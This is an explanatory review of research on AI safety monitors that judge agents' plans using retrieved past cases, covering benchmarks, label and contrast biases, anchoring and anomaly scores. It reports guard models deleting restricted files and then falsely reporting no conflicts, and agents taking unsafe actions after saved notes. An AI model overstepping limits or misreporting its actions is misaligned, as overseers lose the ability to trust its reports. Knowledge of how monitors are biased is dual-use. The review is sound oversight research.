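5. *Retrieve.* When a new run arrives, the software finds the eight stored cases with the most similar content, re-ranks them by their tags and keeps the top three.
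6. *Judge.* The model reads the three cases with their rationales, then labels the new run.

The retrieval step uses two formulas. For each stored case j, the software first calculates

content score = cos(c, cⱼ)

where c and cⱼ are the embeddings of the new run and the stored case, and cos is their cosine similarity. It keeps the eight highest scores. For those eight it calculates

tag score = w₁ · cos(s, sⱼ) + w₂ · cos(r, rⱼ) + w₃ · cos(b, bⱼ)

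where s, r and b are the embeddings of the scenario, risk and behaviour tags. The team chose the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ by trial.

The tags can help when two cases are worded alike but carry different risks. Suppose the online shop's agent plans to drop a column from the live database, and the three tags have equal weight. A stored case about the same change in a test copy might have a content score of 0.97 but tag similarities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6, for a tag score of 0.6. A case about deleting an old table from a live database might have a content score of 0.85 but tag similarities of 0.9 throughout, so it would rank higher.

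However, the behaviour tag already contains a rough verdict, because the prompt requires the model to explain why the behaviour was unsafe or how it remained safe. If the model misses the danger in a new run, the search may favour cases in which an agent behaved safely. When an overseer is judging a plan, the model would also have to guess the tag, because the agent hasn't acted yet.

The clustering is also poorly suited to rare harms. FINCH never leaves a record in a group of its own, so an unusual case joins a group of more ordinary cases and is unlikely to be the record nearest the centre. Luo and colleagues accept this because they want cases that represent common patterns, but an overseer may care most about the one run in which an agent found a stray access token and used it.

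### Results on R-Judge and ASSEBench

Luo and colleagues tested ten models as judges, with and without the memory. One test set was R-Judge, an existing collection of short agent records that people had labelled safe or unsafe. The team built the other, ASSEBench, by running agents on tasks from four earlier safety and security benchmarks and having human experts label the results. ASSEBench has 817 records about security, which involve deliberate attacks, and 1,476 about safety, where the agent causes harm by itself. Two further versions of the safety set apply a strict or a lenient standard to borderline cases.

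The main measure is *F1*, which combines precision with the detection rate (the share of unsafe records that the judge flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. With Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking as the judge, retrieving past cases raised F1 from 82.3 to 96.3 out of 100 on R-Judge, from 67.3 to 93.2 on ASSEBench's security records, and from 61.8 to 91.6 on its safety records. All ten models improved on every set, but some gains were much smaller. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, rose from 85.5 to 89.0 on the safety records.

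The published rates for Gemini on R-Judge imply that adding the memory reduced its misses from 52 to 11 among 298 unsafe records, and its false alarms from 54 to 11 among 266 safe records. These counts cover all 564 records, although Luo and colleagues say they excluded the 24 stored cases from the test. The discrepancy matters little, because even if the totals include 24 correct answers on stored cases, accuracy with the memory is still about 96% on the other records.

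More than half of these records are unsafe, a far higher share than in normal use. If one run in a hundred were unsafe and the error rates stayed the same, the judge with the memory would raise about 96 correct alerts and 410 false ones over 10,000 runs. Without the memory, it would raise 83 correct alerts and about 2,010 false ones. Investigators would therefore have far fewer alerts to check with the memory, although four in five would still be false.

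Part of the improvement probably comes from learning where the annotators drew the line. On the ASSEBench safety records, the memory made a lenient judge stricter and a strict judge more lenient:

| Judge | Unsafe records flagged | Safe records flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking alone | 48% | 8% |
| With memory | 91% | 10% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone | 100% | 41% |
| With memory | 94% | 21% |

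Claude's change could be mostly a shift in how readily it flags a record. Such a shift can't explain Gemini's change, because Gemini found nearly twice as many unsafe records with hardly any more false alarms. But the judges without memory used a general prompt from R-Judge, while ASSEBench's annotators followed written criteria. Giving a judge those criteria might have produced some of the same improvement without any stored cases.

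### Comparison with experts and trained models

Luo and colleagues also asked experts who had not worked on ASSEBench to label 50 records from each of six sets, including three of ASSEBench's source benchmarks. The experts worked alone and could not look anything up.

| Test set | Gemini alone | Gemini with memory | Average expert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R-Judge | 81.2% | 96.1% | 95.7% |
| AgentHarm | 58.0% | 99.4% | 99.3% |
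| ASSEBench security | 72.3% | 93.2% | 94.3% |
| ASSEBench safety | 67.8% | 90.9% | 94.0% |
| AgentSecurityBench | 61.8% | 93.3% | 96.7% |
| AgentSafetyBench | 67.0% | 89.1% | 93.3% |

The team describes this as human-level accuracy. That is fair for R-Judge and AgentHarm, and perhaps for the ASSEBench security records, but the judge was three to four percentage points below the experts on the other three sets. AgentHarm is also an easy test, because its requests are openly harmful and agents usually refuse them. The experts judged only 50 records per set, so differences of a few points either way could be chance.

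An organisation with enough labelled runs could train a judge instead. ShieldAgent, a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained on 4,000 labelled records, had an F1 of 83.7 on R-Judge. Without that training, Qwen2.5-7B scored 70.2 alone and 76.7 with AgentAuditor's memory, so 24 labelled cases gave about half the improvement that 4,000 did. *HazardAuditor* (2026) reports a trained guard model with an F1 of 91.5 on the ASSEBench safety records, almost the same as Gemini with the memory.

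The memory reduces labelling but adds computation to each judgment, because the model has to tag the run and read three other cases. On R-Judge, judging took two to five times as much computing time with the memory, depending on the model. Luo and colleagues also report inconsistent F1 scores for one of those models, Qwen2.5-32B, when it uses the memory. The score is 95.7 in their main results but 87.0 in their comparison of computing time. The higher figure is identical to the one for QwQ-32B, so it may be a copying error.

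### Relevance, quantity and explanation

To find out which parts of the design matter, Luo and colleagues changed them one at a time, using Gemini on R-Judge:

| Cases in the judge's prompt | F1 | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 82.3 | 81.2% |
| Three closest | 96.3 | 96.1% |
| Three closest, without using tags | 94.3 | 94.1% |
| Fourth to sixth closest | 92.7 | 91.3% |
| Three at random | 85.1 | 82.8% |
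| Three closest, without rationales | 83.7 | 83.3% |
| All 24 | 76.3 | 72.0% |

The monitor scored 11 points higher with the closest cases than with random ones, so relevance matters. But the search doesn't have to be perfect, since the fourth to sixth closest cases still gave most of the benefit. Leaving out the tags lowered the score by only two points, or about 11 more errors in 564 records.

The judge did worse with all 24 cases in the prompt than with none. Because most of the 24 have little to do with any given run, this test changes relevance as well as quantity, and it doesn't show whether five or ten close matches would be better than three. Estimating a base rate takes dozens of similar runs, so an overseer who wants a base rate as well as example cases would probably have to calculate the rate separately and put only a few cases in the prompt.

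Explanations matter about as much as relevance. The large improvement appeared only when the judge saw both a similar case and the reasoning behind its label. Three close cases with labels but no rationales scored only 1.4 points higher than no cases at all. The rationales may help by acting as a checklist, since the prompt's template for them covers the user's request, the agent's thinking, any outside material and the agent's response in turn. But random cases with rationales added less than three points. Asking Gemini to reason step by step without any cases reduced its F1 to 81.0, because it raised more false alarms.

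This is a problem for the simplest version of the outside view, in which a monitor receives a line such as "3 rollbacks in 40 similar runs". The experiment suggests that a monitor may make little use of bare labels, though it did not test counts.

Adding rationales to outcome labels would risk justifying misleading labels, because AgentAuditor's model has to explain whatever label it receives. If a harmless column drop coincided with an unrelated outage and the log recorded "harm", the model would write a plausible account of why the drop was dangerous. The overseer would therefore need someone to establish the cause of a bad outcome before the case was stored.

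The results also depend heavily on settings that an overseer would find hard to choose in advance. When the team replaced FINCH with K-medoids, another common clustering method, and again stored 24 cases, F1 fell from 96.3 to 89.7. F1 was 92.2 with embeddings of 384 numbers and 94.1 with 768, instead of the 512 used for the 96.3 score. Luo and colleagues compared these settings on R-Judge and then used one of the best, so their main R-Judge score is probably somewhat too high. An organisation should choose its settings on one part of its log and test them on another.

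### Unfamiliar cases and missing replications

In the main tests, the stored cases came from the same dataset as the cases being judged. A deployed monitor would often face less familiar work. Luo and colleagues simulated this by building the memory from R-Judge and using it to judge ASSEBench records:

| Source of the stored cases | F1 on safety records | F1 on security records |
| --- | --- | --- |
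| No stored cases | 61.8 | 67.3 |
| R-Judge | 86.4 | 84.6 |
| The same set as the test | 91.6 | 93.2 |

The unfamiliar memory gave about four fifths of the improvement on safety and two thirds on security. This is encouraging for an organisation with only a few well-judged cases from other work. It also suggests that much of the benefit comes from seeing how to apply a general standard, and less from finding a near-copy of the present run.

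The two datasets partly overlap, however. One of the benchmarks behind ASSEBench, AgentSafetyBench, includes material taken from R-Judge, and both drew on some of the same earlier collections. A stricter test would use a kind of work missing from every source of stored cases and check whether the monitor detects that the cases it retrieves are irrelevant.

The records are also much simpler than the runs that many overseers now judge. An average R-Judge record has 2.6 turns and 206 words, whereas the shop's agent worked for an hour before proposing its change. A single embedding of a run that long could easily lose the one command that matters. The judges were models from 2024 and early 2025, and stronger models may need less help from examples.

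No independent team appears to have repeated the test of AgentAuditor's memory. *DRAFT* (2026) lists AgentAuditor's scores on ASSEBench, but takes some of them from the original paper. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) uses a judge called AgentAuditor for comparison, but describes it as a plain prompt for a safety analysis and a verdict, with no retrieved cases.

F1 measures how well the judge's verdicts match the annotators', so a high score doesn't show that a judge using the outside view can predict which approved plans will cause harm.

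### Separate memories for separate harms

*Workerville* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, later used the design to measure how agents behave at work. It placed agents in simulated organisations where a demanding supervisor or careless colleagues might push them towards unsafe actions. Three judges then reviewed each finished run, one for unauthorised disclosure, one for destructive operations and one for poor or incomplete work.

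Each judge has its own memory, with 241, 238 and 477 cases respectively. People reviewed the cases and recorded the reasons for each label, so the judges don't depend on a model's explanation of somebody else's verdict. Retrieval is simpler than in AgentAuditor because the software takes the three cases with the highest cosine similarity and doesn't re-rank them by tags.

Keeping a separate memory for each kind of risk lets the same run count as unsafe for one risk and safe for another. Suppose an agent drops a database column and breaks the billing job, but reveals no private data. That run should be labelled "unsafe" for destructive operations but "safe" for disclosure. If the store had only one label per run, a judge checking for leaks could receive this run as an "unsafe" precedent, even though it leaked nothing. An organisation could likewise record separately whether each run lost data,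 caused an outage or exposed information.

The judges must also assess the agent by its actions, as shown by tool calls and changes to the system, not by its stated intentions. Luo, Mao and colleagues report checking the judges' verdicts against independent human labels and against judges built on other models. But the main experiments compare agents, not judges with and without a memory, so they provide no new measure of how much the stored cases help.

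### Precedents that decide how closely to look

A retrieved case can also affect how much scrutiny a plan receives. *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepResearchGuard, which checks agents that search the web and write reports. It has separate guards for the user's request, the research plan, the sources and the final report. It keeps each guard's past decisions in a long-term store, along with a category, a severity from 1 to 3, and the guard's confidence and reasons.

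Before judging a new item, the guard looks up similar past ones. If they were high-risk, or if the guard had little confidence in its decisions about them, it switches from a standard to a cautious setting. The cautious setting lets the guard use more compute for reasoning and raises the confidence it needs to decide without a person, for example from 0.5 to 0.7. A guard that is 60% confident in its verdict on a plan would decide alone under the standard setting but ask a person under the cautious one.

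This is a sensible use of weak evidence, because a loosely similar failure may justify ten minutes of an engineer's time even if it is a poor reason to refuse the shop's column drop. But the stored decisions are mostly the guard's own, except where a person corrected them. An organisation could improve the design by also storing what happened afterwards.

Huang and colleagues tested the system on 828 requests, some harmful and some harmless. Across five models, the average success rate against harmful material rose from 40% to 57%, while wrongful refusals of harmless requests fell from 12% to 6%. They then added the guards one at a time to an agent running o4-mini. The request guard alone raised the success rate from 32% to 45%, and adding the plan guard raised it to 48%. Each guard came with its memory, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the stored cases from the effect of an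 extra check.

### Storing checks and rules

A monitor can store safety checks instead of past cases. *AGrail* (2025) describes a guardrail that generates checks for an agent's task, adjusts them during use and stores the effective ones. After a few runs in which dropping a database column went badly, its memory might contain the check "confirm that a fresh backup exists". The check is short and can apply to a table or tool that the agent has never touched. But it doesn't record how often the problem occurred, so an overseer who wants a base rate must also keep the original runs.

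Turning cases into rules can also hide the fact that similar cases have different labels. *LiSA* (2026) argues that simple retrieval is more fragile in a guardrail than in an ordinary assistant, because a badly chosen memory can let a dangerous action through rather than just make an answer worse. When similar cases have different labels, LiSA refines its rules locally instead of merging the cases into one broad rule. At the shop, that might mean one rule for dropping columns that the accounts team uses and another for other drops.

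LiSA also limits how readily it reuses a broad rule, using a cautious lower estimate of the rule's accuracy that depends on how much evidence supports it. This adds some of the statistical discipline of a base rate to a memory of past cases. Suppose one rule has been right 3 times out of 3 and another 95 times out of 100. If we start by assuming that every accuracy is equally likely, we can be 95% confident that the first rule is right more than 47% of the time and that the second is right more than about 90% of the time. The system would therefore rely more on the second rule, despite its five mistakes.

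Another approach is to retrieve contrasting examples. *ExpGuard* (2026) mentions Membrane, which uses contrasting safety memories to help distinguish harmful requests from benign ones. A monitor judging a plan to drop a column might receive one case where the drop broke a report and one where it was harmless. This would direct the monitor to the difference between the cases, which three similar cases that all ended well would not do.

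### Lessons from content moderation

Content moderators tried retrieving labelled examples before most of these agent monitors existed. Class-RAG, a 2024 system, finds posts similar to the one under review and adds them, with their labels, to a language model's prompt. *CARO* (Wu, Lu and Mou, 2026) compares Class-RAG with several ways of training a model on the same kind of data. The comparison uses Chinese posts, many of them borderline, and every version is built on Qwen2.5-7B.

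| Method | Average F1 | Political content | Biased content |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model alone | 64.3 | 54.9 | 60.1 |
| Class-RAG | 75.5 | 74.9 | 68.0 |
| Ordinary training on labelled posts | 84.2 | 82.8 | 70.7 |
| CARO | 89.2 | 89.5 | 81.2 |

Retrieval helped considerably, but less than ordinary training. The difference from CARO was especially large for political and biased content, where the rules are more open to interpretation. Wu and colleagues suggest two reasons. A fixed store may not contain a case that fits a difficult post, and a model given a good case has not necessarily learned how to reason from it.

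CARO addresses both by training the model, Qwen, to use analogies. For each training example, software retrieves 32 similar posts, and a stronger model writes reasoning that compares the example with them. If the reasoning leads to the wrong label, the stronger model tries again. Qwen then learns from the results, and a further round of training rewards it for reasoning by analogy. Once trained, Qwen writes its own comparison cases instead of searching a database.

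The training seems essential. When a separate model generated comparison cases for a model without this training, the average F1 was only 72.9, slightly below Class-RAG. The analogies seem to matter too, because training on ordinary step-by-step reasoning gave an average F1 of 80.0. This agrees with the AgentAuditor experiment, in which similar cases helped much more when the judge was also shown how to reason from them.

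An organisation with a large log could therefore train its monitor to compare plans with past runs, and still retrieve real runs when the monitor is in use. CARO's invented cases may help a model apply a rule about biased language, but they would be a poor substitute for real runs, because an overseer can't check them against a log or use them to estimate how often similar plans end badly.

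## Experiments on how retrieved cases bias a monitor's decision

Retrieved cases made AgentAuditor's judges more accurate, but human annotators had labelled all those cases. An organisation's own log will contain some wrong labels. Even a correctly labelled case can cause a mistake if the monitor applies it to a plan that differs in one important way. Two experiments from November 2026 altered the retrieved cases to measure how much each problem affects a monitor's decision.

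### Changing labels and facts separately

Yao and colleagues asked models to approve or deny refund, warranty and claim requests. They paraphrased nine public policies, including Airbnb's refund policy and Apple's warranty, into five or six criteria each, and wrote 310 requests. They kept the 65 that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sometimes approved and sometimes denied. For each of the 65, they wrote six near-copies with a few details changed, three that merit approval under the policy and three that merit denial. Three people who knew only the written policies checked 70 of the near-copies and agreed with the intended answer every time.

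In one request, an Airbnb guest wants a refund because the hot water runs out after ten minutes. The policy covers advertised amenities that don't work, but not minor inconveniences. One near-copy that merits denial says the guests had left the tap running for an hour. One that merits approval says there was no hot water at all. DeepSeek decided the original request six times in each condition:

| Three precedents shown | Approvals |
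| --- | --- |
| None | 3 of 6 |
| Cases that merit denial, marked "deny" | 0 of 6 |
| The same cases, marked "approve" | 6 of 6 |
| The same cases, with no decision shown | 6 of 6 |
| Cases that merit approval, with no decision shown | 0 of 6 |

Across all 65 requests, DeepSeek approved 51.5% without precedents. With them, its approval rate depended on both the facts and the recorded decision:

| Recorded decision | Cases that merit approval | Cases that merit denial |
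| --- | --- | --- |
| Approve | 40.0% | 76.7% |
| None shown | 34.6% | 58.5% |
| Deny | 6.4% | 32.1% |

The *label effect* is the difference between the top and bottom rows. Changing "deny" to "approve" raised the approval rate by 33.6 points in the first column and 44.6 in the second, an average of 39.1. The middle row shows a *contrast effect* in the opposite direction. When the cases were shown without decisions, DeepSeek's approval rate was 24 points lower after cases that merit approval than after cases that merit denial.

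Together, the two effects made DeepSeek refuse more often after correct precedents of either kind. It approved 40.0% of requests after correctly approved cases and 32.1% after correctly denied ones, both well below its rate with no precedents.

Warnings reduced the label effect but did not eliminate it. The effect fell from 39.0 points to 21.8 when the prompt said that past decisions might be wrong and that the decision should follow the written criteria. A direct instruction not to rely on recorded decisions reduced it only to 29.1. In a separate test with fictional policies, letting the model reason before it answered reduced the effect from 55.1 points to 37.5.

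The label effect depended strongly on how closely the cases matched. When DeepSeek saw near-copies of a different request under the same policy, the effect fell from 39.6 points to 6.3, too small to distinguish from chance. Lyu, Min and colleagues (2022) described a similar "copying effect" in older models in *Z-ICL*. They asked GPT-J and GPT-NeoX to classify product reviews and included a copy of the review being classified, with the wrong label, among the examples. The models repeated the wrong label 74% and 82% of the time. With randomly chosen examples, wrong labels made little difference. A search that finds closer matches could therefore make a wrong label more harmful to the monitor's decision.

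### Differences between models and the contrast effect

Yao and colleagues repeated the test on three Claude and three GPT models. In this table, a negative contrast effect means fewer approvals after cases that merit approval:

| Model | Label effect | Contrast effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (small) | +28.2 | −22.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (middle) | +11.0 | −27.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (large) | −4.4 | −19.0 |
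| GPT-6 Luna (small) | +23.3 | −19.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra (middle) | +3.8 | −12.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (large) | −3.1 | −27.2 |

The small models and Claude Sonnet followed the labels. The label effects for Opus, Terra and Sol were too small to distinguish from zero. In a second set of near-copies, which changed only the detail that made the request a close call, Sol moved 7.9 points away from the labels.

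The researchers chose the requests because DeepSeek found them difficult, so the larger models may have found many of them easy. That can't fully explain why the labels had little average effect on those models, because the facts of the same precedents strongly affected their decisions. An average near zero can also hide changes that cancel out. In the second set, "approve" labels made Opus approve 11 of the requests more often and 20 less often.

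All six models showed the contrast effect in both sets of near-copies. One explanation is that the model learns from a strong case what the present one lacks. A guest who had ten minutes of hot water has a weaker claim than one who had none, and the model may treat that difference as decisive even if it isn't under the policy. The other explanation is that strong cases simply raise the standard the model applies. Yao and colleagues compared requests that people would approve with requests that people would deny, but DeepSeek's contrast effect was about 25 points in both groups, so the data don't favour either explanation.

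*AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (2024) found a similar pattern in models that judged how relevant documents were to a search. The models tended to give a document a lower score after a series of highly relevant ones.

The contrast effect suggests that examples of past disasters could make a monitor less careful. If the search returns two runs that wiped an entire database, the online shop's plan to drop one column may look mild beside them. Nobody appears to have tested this with agents' plans.

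### Wrong labels in a searchable store

In the earlier tests, the researchers chose the precedents themselves. They then put all 780 near-copies in a store and used a keyword search to pick the three closest cases for each request. Marking all the retrieved cases "approve" instead of "deny" raised DeepSeek's approvals by 71.0 points.

They also reversed every label in the store, so that correct decisions became wrong. This moved DeepSeek's approvals 24.9 points towards the wrong labels. The shift was probably smaller because a search often returns cases with mixed decisions, and reversing two approvals and one denial still leaves a mixture. When the store contained no near-copies of the request, the shift was still 15.6 points. Opus and Sol showed no detectable shift.

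A label can be wrong for its own case but match the right answer to the new one, so a decision that moves towards a wrong label is not always a mistake. The researchers therefore compared the decisions with the consensus of the three people, who agreed on 39 requests. DeepSeek matched the consensus 20.5 points more often than without precedents when all three labels agreed with it, and 18.6 points less often when all three contradicted it.

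Even correctly labelled cases from the search reduced the larger models' agreement with the people, by 19.7 points for Opus and 15.4 points for Sol compared with no cases. Reversing the labels raised Opus's agreement by 12.0 points. The policies did not directly settle most of these requests, so the consensus is a judgment on close calls, not a firm answer. The stored cases were also unusually difficult, because the researchers wrote them to fall narrowly on one side or the other of the line.

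These results are less encouraging than AgentAuditor's, perhaps because the models here already had the written policy, while AgentAuditor's judges lacked the annotators' criteria. An organisation with clear rules may gain less from precedents than one whose standards exist mainly in its reviewers' past decisions.

### Correct decisions that lead to violations

A precedent can also mislead when its label is correct and the monitor itself made the decision. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies small guard models that run on a user's device. A larger model in the cloud sends requests, and the guard carries each one out, skips it or asks the user. The guard's precedents are its own earlier decisions in the session, so it resembles a monitor that reviews a series of actions in one conversation.

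Each session had ten items. In one task, the guard cleaned up old files, and the seventh file was under a legal hold that forbade its deletion. The researchers changed only the third file. In one version it was an ordinary file. In the other it was a "look-alike", a file whose legal hold the legal department had lifted, so deleting it was correct. Two similar tasks involved large refunds and software packages that were still in use. The *safe rate* is the share of sessions in which the guard did not act on the restricted item:

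| Guard model | Safe rate after an ordinary item | Safe rate after a look-alike |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nemotron-3.5 | 94.5% | 47.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 99.0% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.5% | 76.6% |
| granite-4.2-8B | 94.8% | 85.9% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 100.0% | 96.2% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 100.0% | 99.7% |

Tian and colleagues call this *correct-precedent generalization*. The safe rate fell in all 13 open-weight models they tested, and by more than five points in ten of them. These figures come from the settings that produced the largest effect in each model, so they may overstate the typical effect. The guards answered without a separate reasoning step, but the problem also appeared in a customer-service test with reasoning switched on, where Nemotron-3.5's violations rose from 18 to 237 in 384 sessions.

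To find the cause, the researchers edited the guards' histories:

- *Replacing the action.* They changed the guard's release of the look-alike to a skip and ran the model again from the restricted item. It became more likely to skip that item too. The same edit to an ordinary item had only about a fifth as much effect on skipping.
- *Deleting the look-alike.* They took sessions that ended in a violation and removed the look-alike from the history. This removed between 23% and 96% of the probability of a violation, depending on the model, beyond the effect of deleting an ordinary item.
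- *Changing the resemblance.* In a task about timesheets, the restricted item claimed 63 hours without the necessary exception. Nemotron-3.5 approved it 5% of the time with no precedent, 30% after correctly approving a sheet for 48.5 hours, and 91% after one for 57 hours.
- *Changing the number.* One look-alike was enough to raise violations, and three more added little.

The guards therefore seem to repeat their earlier action on a similar item without checking whether the exception still applies. They don't appear to break rules knowingly, since most of the models that the researchers asked for a one-word verdict before each action wrote "ALLOWED" before the extra violations. Some also gave false reasons afterwards. One guard deleted a file that was still on hold, then reported that there had been no conflicts because the legal department had released the files. An overseer who relied on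 that summary would miss the violation.

### Two remedies for correct-precedent generalization

The simplest remedy is to write each item's status next to it, such as "hold active" or "hold lifted". This removed at least 87% of the effect in every model tested, more than repeating the rule did in the models where the researchers compared the two. But the label also gives the guard the answer, and Tian and colleagues point out that a system with access to the true status could block the action itself. If the shop's software can check for a fresh backup, it could refuse any column drop without one, whatever the monitor decides.

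The second remedy trains guards on pairs of cases. Each practice session contained a restricted item and a look-alike whose restriction someone had lifted. In matching sessions, the first item's restriction was lifted too, so the guards could not learn to always refuse it. Qwen3.8-27B, which has little of the problem, worked through the sessions. The guards then learned to reproduce its replies at four points in each session, including its decisions on the two paired items.

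In all 11 guards trained this way, the safe rate after a look-alike rose to nearly 100% on new examples. The guards still released items whose restrictions had been lifted, and their scores on a general knowledge test did not fall by more than the researchers' margin. Most of the guards kept the benefit on two kinds of task absent from the training, but in Nemotron-Cascade-2 the training removed only about 9% of the effect on those tasks.

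Training on examples without the look-alikes lowered granite-4.2-8B's safe rate from 82% to 42%. Guards trained on the actions of Nemotron-3.5, the most affected model, had safe rates below 40%. An organisation that trains a monitor on an older monitor's verdicts could pass the older monitor's weakness on to the new one.

Notes that an agent saves in one session can also bias its decisions in later ones. In Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026), *The Memory Trap*, users told agents to stop asking for confirmation during minor coding chores, and the agents saved notes about it. With those notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 took unsafe actions in 35% to 81% of later high-stakes tasks, compared with less than 1% without them. Notes could also make a judge too strict. After users complained about feedback that had missed errors, Opus 4.7's notes raised the rate at which it wrongly criticized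 sound arguments from about 1% to 60%. A monitor that keeps notes on its past failures could similarly start blocking harmless plans.

### Anchoring in model judges

*Anchoring* is the tendency to move an estimate towards a number or verdict seen beforehand, even an irrelevant one. It matters here because an overseer might show the monitor a base rate, a risk score or an earlier verdict on the same plan.

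In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave a "prior score", which was a random number below 4. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores in that condition. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average fell by 0.71, and the share of texts it scored at 4 or above fell by 22 percentage points. The effect was weakest for code review.

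They also tested GPT-4.1 on a company's messages, which people had sorted into three categories. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of an earlier classifier's errors when it did not see the classifier's label and 11.3% when it did. Where the classifier had been right, showing GPT-4.1 a wrong label lowered its accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. A warning to disregard earlier results prevented that loss of accuracy but did not reduce the shift in a test with numerical scores.

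A warning can also make a judge stop using good evidence. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), some judges missed outdated documents because they relied on an incomplete record. After a warning that the record was incomplete, Gemini and GPT-5.5 caught most or all of the cases they had missed, but false alarms returned to about the level seen without the record. The judges seemed to switch from relying on the record to ignoring it, whereas an overseer would want them to weigh each item in it.

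A monitor's own earlier verdicts can have a similar effect, even if the cases are not close matches. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) tested 12 models by putting a series of mostly "yes" or mostly "no" verdicts before a new item. On average, the history moved the new verdict about five points towards the majority answer. The effect was roughly twice as large for items the model was unsure about, and five earlier verdicts had as much influence as fifty. Temkit recommends starting a new conversation for each item.

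Using a stronger model may not eliminate anchoring. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) cites research that found less anchoring in larger models and reasoning models, but also research that found it persisted in stronger GPT models.

### What to show a monitor, and when

An overseer can keep precedents from biasing the review of a plan's merits by completing that review before the monitor sees any. The software would save the verdict, then retrieve similar runs and combine the two by a fixed rule. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested a related procedure on judges of text summaries. The judge first wrote notes on each criterion, with supporting passages, then scored the summaries from those notes alone and could not edit them. Misleading labels affected its rankings and explanations less than they did in ordinary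 judging.

Hiding the record from the final judge is not always enough. In *Who Makes the Decision?*, Chaughule, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a system that looks for illicit cryptocurrency payments. Its judge followed a risk score even when the researchers had changed it. Hiding the score from the judge did not solve the problem, because another agent had already seen it while gathering the evidence. At the shop, an agent that knows column drops rarely fail might not look for a nightly report that uses the column. Whoever gathers the facts for the merits review should therefore also work without the record.

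Tian and colleagues tested a simpler form of separation. Whenever a guard's verdict was to release an item, the same model judged that item again in a fresh conversation. This removed most of the effect when results were pooled across seven models, but none of it in granite-4.2-8B, and it made the guards ask users more often. No published study seems to have tested the whole sequence on agents' plans, where the monitor first judges a plan on its merits and then considers past outcomes.

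The monitor can also be shown a count instead of full cases. A count such as "3 rollbacks in 40 similar runs" gives it no single case to copy and no vivid disaster to compare the plan with, although the number could still act as an anchor. *CogBias* (2026) cites evidence that people and language models neglect base rates less when they see them as natural frequencies, such as 3 in 40. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), two models used base rates quite accurately when asked to reason. But these are general reasoning tests, and no study has yet directly compared counts with full cases in a monitor's prompt.

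Organisations also need to check labels before they store them. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, measured how this affects agents that reuse their own past work:

| What the agent stored | Medical-records tasks solved | Driving tasks solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% |
| Every run | 13.0% | 32.5% |
| Runs a model judged good | 31.4% | 37.0% |
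| Runs that matched the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% |

Storing everything was worse than storing nothing new, and a model's check was not always good enough. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) describes a further risk, in which a lesson from a faulty run shapes later runs, and the system then draws new lessons from them. These agents were doing tasks rather than monitoring, but a monitor that stores its own verdicts could create the same loop. An organisation should check those verdicts against outcomes where possible, but a blocked plan has no outcome to check. Even perfect labels would not prevent the contrast effect or correct-precedent generalization.

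The overseer can address those problems more directly by showing the monitor the facts that distinguish each past run from the present plan. At the shop, the monitor could see the same few fields for every retrieved column drop and for the new plan, such as whether there was a fresh backup and whether anything outside the codebase read the column. The status test by Tian and colleagues supports this, but their guards received the deciding fact for each item, so it is less clear how well the method works when nobody knows in advance which fact will matter.

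An organisation can test its own monitor with the method Yao and colleagues used. It takes plans that the monitor sometimes approves and sometimes blocks, shows each one with similar past runs, and then reverses the recorded decisions on those runs without changing the facts. If the monitor's own decisions change to match the reversed ones, it is relying on the recorded decisions too heavily. A second test, which removes the recorded decisions and changes the facts of the past runs, would reveal a contrast effect. Models from the same family gave very different results, so the organisation should repeat both tests whenever it changes the model.

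## Tests of anomaly detectors built from normal runs

An anomaly detector can't copy a wrong decision from the log, because it uses neither recorded decisions nor outcome labels. It needs only a set of mostly ordinary runs, which any organisation with working agents already has.

### Scores and thresholds

*LLM4Log* (2026), a review of research on software logs, finds that detectors usually encode each sequence of log entries and then calculate an anomaly score for it.

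One kind of score measures how far a run is from the nearest normal runs. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, give a simple version that they designed for robots:

anomaly score = −(highest cosine similarity to any stored normal case)

A run's score is the negative of its similarity to its closest match, so a higher score means a more unusual run. For example, a run whose closest match has a similarity of 0.95 scores −0.95, while one whose closest match has a similarity of 0.60 scores −0.60. More elaborate scores, such as one that uses the five closest matches, gave similar results.

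Another kind of score measures how improbable a run is under a statistical model of normal runs. If the online shop's agents normally make about 20 tool calls, with a standard deviation of 5, a run with 40 calls is four standard deviations above the average. *Mahalanobis distance* extends this idea to many measurements and accounts for correlations between them, so reading 50 files is less surprising in a long run than in a short one. A Markov chain can also provide such a score, because it assigns a low probability to a run made up of rare moves.

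The overseer needs normal runs outside the baseline to set the alarm threshold, because every stored run matches itself perfectly. Sinha and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing each stored case with all the others. If 95 of 100 held-out normal runs score below −0.80, a threshold of −0.80 will flag about 5% of normal runs. The overseer can set the false alarm rate this way without any examples of harm, but the detection rate is unknown until someone tests the detector on bad runs.

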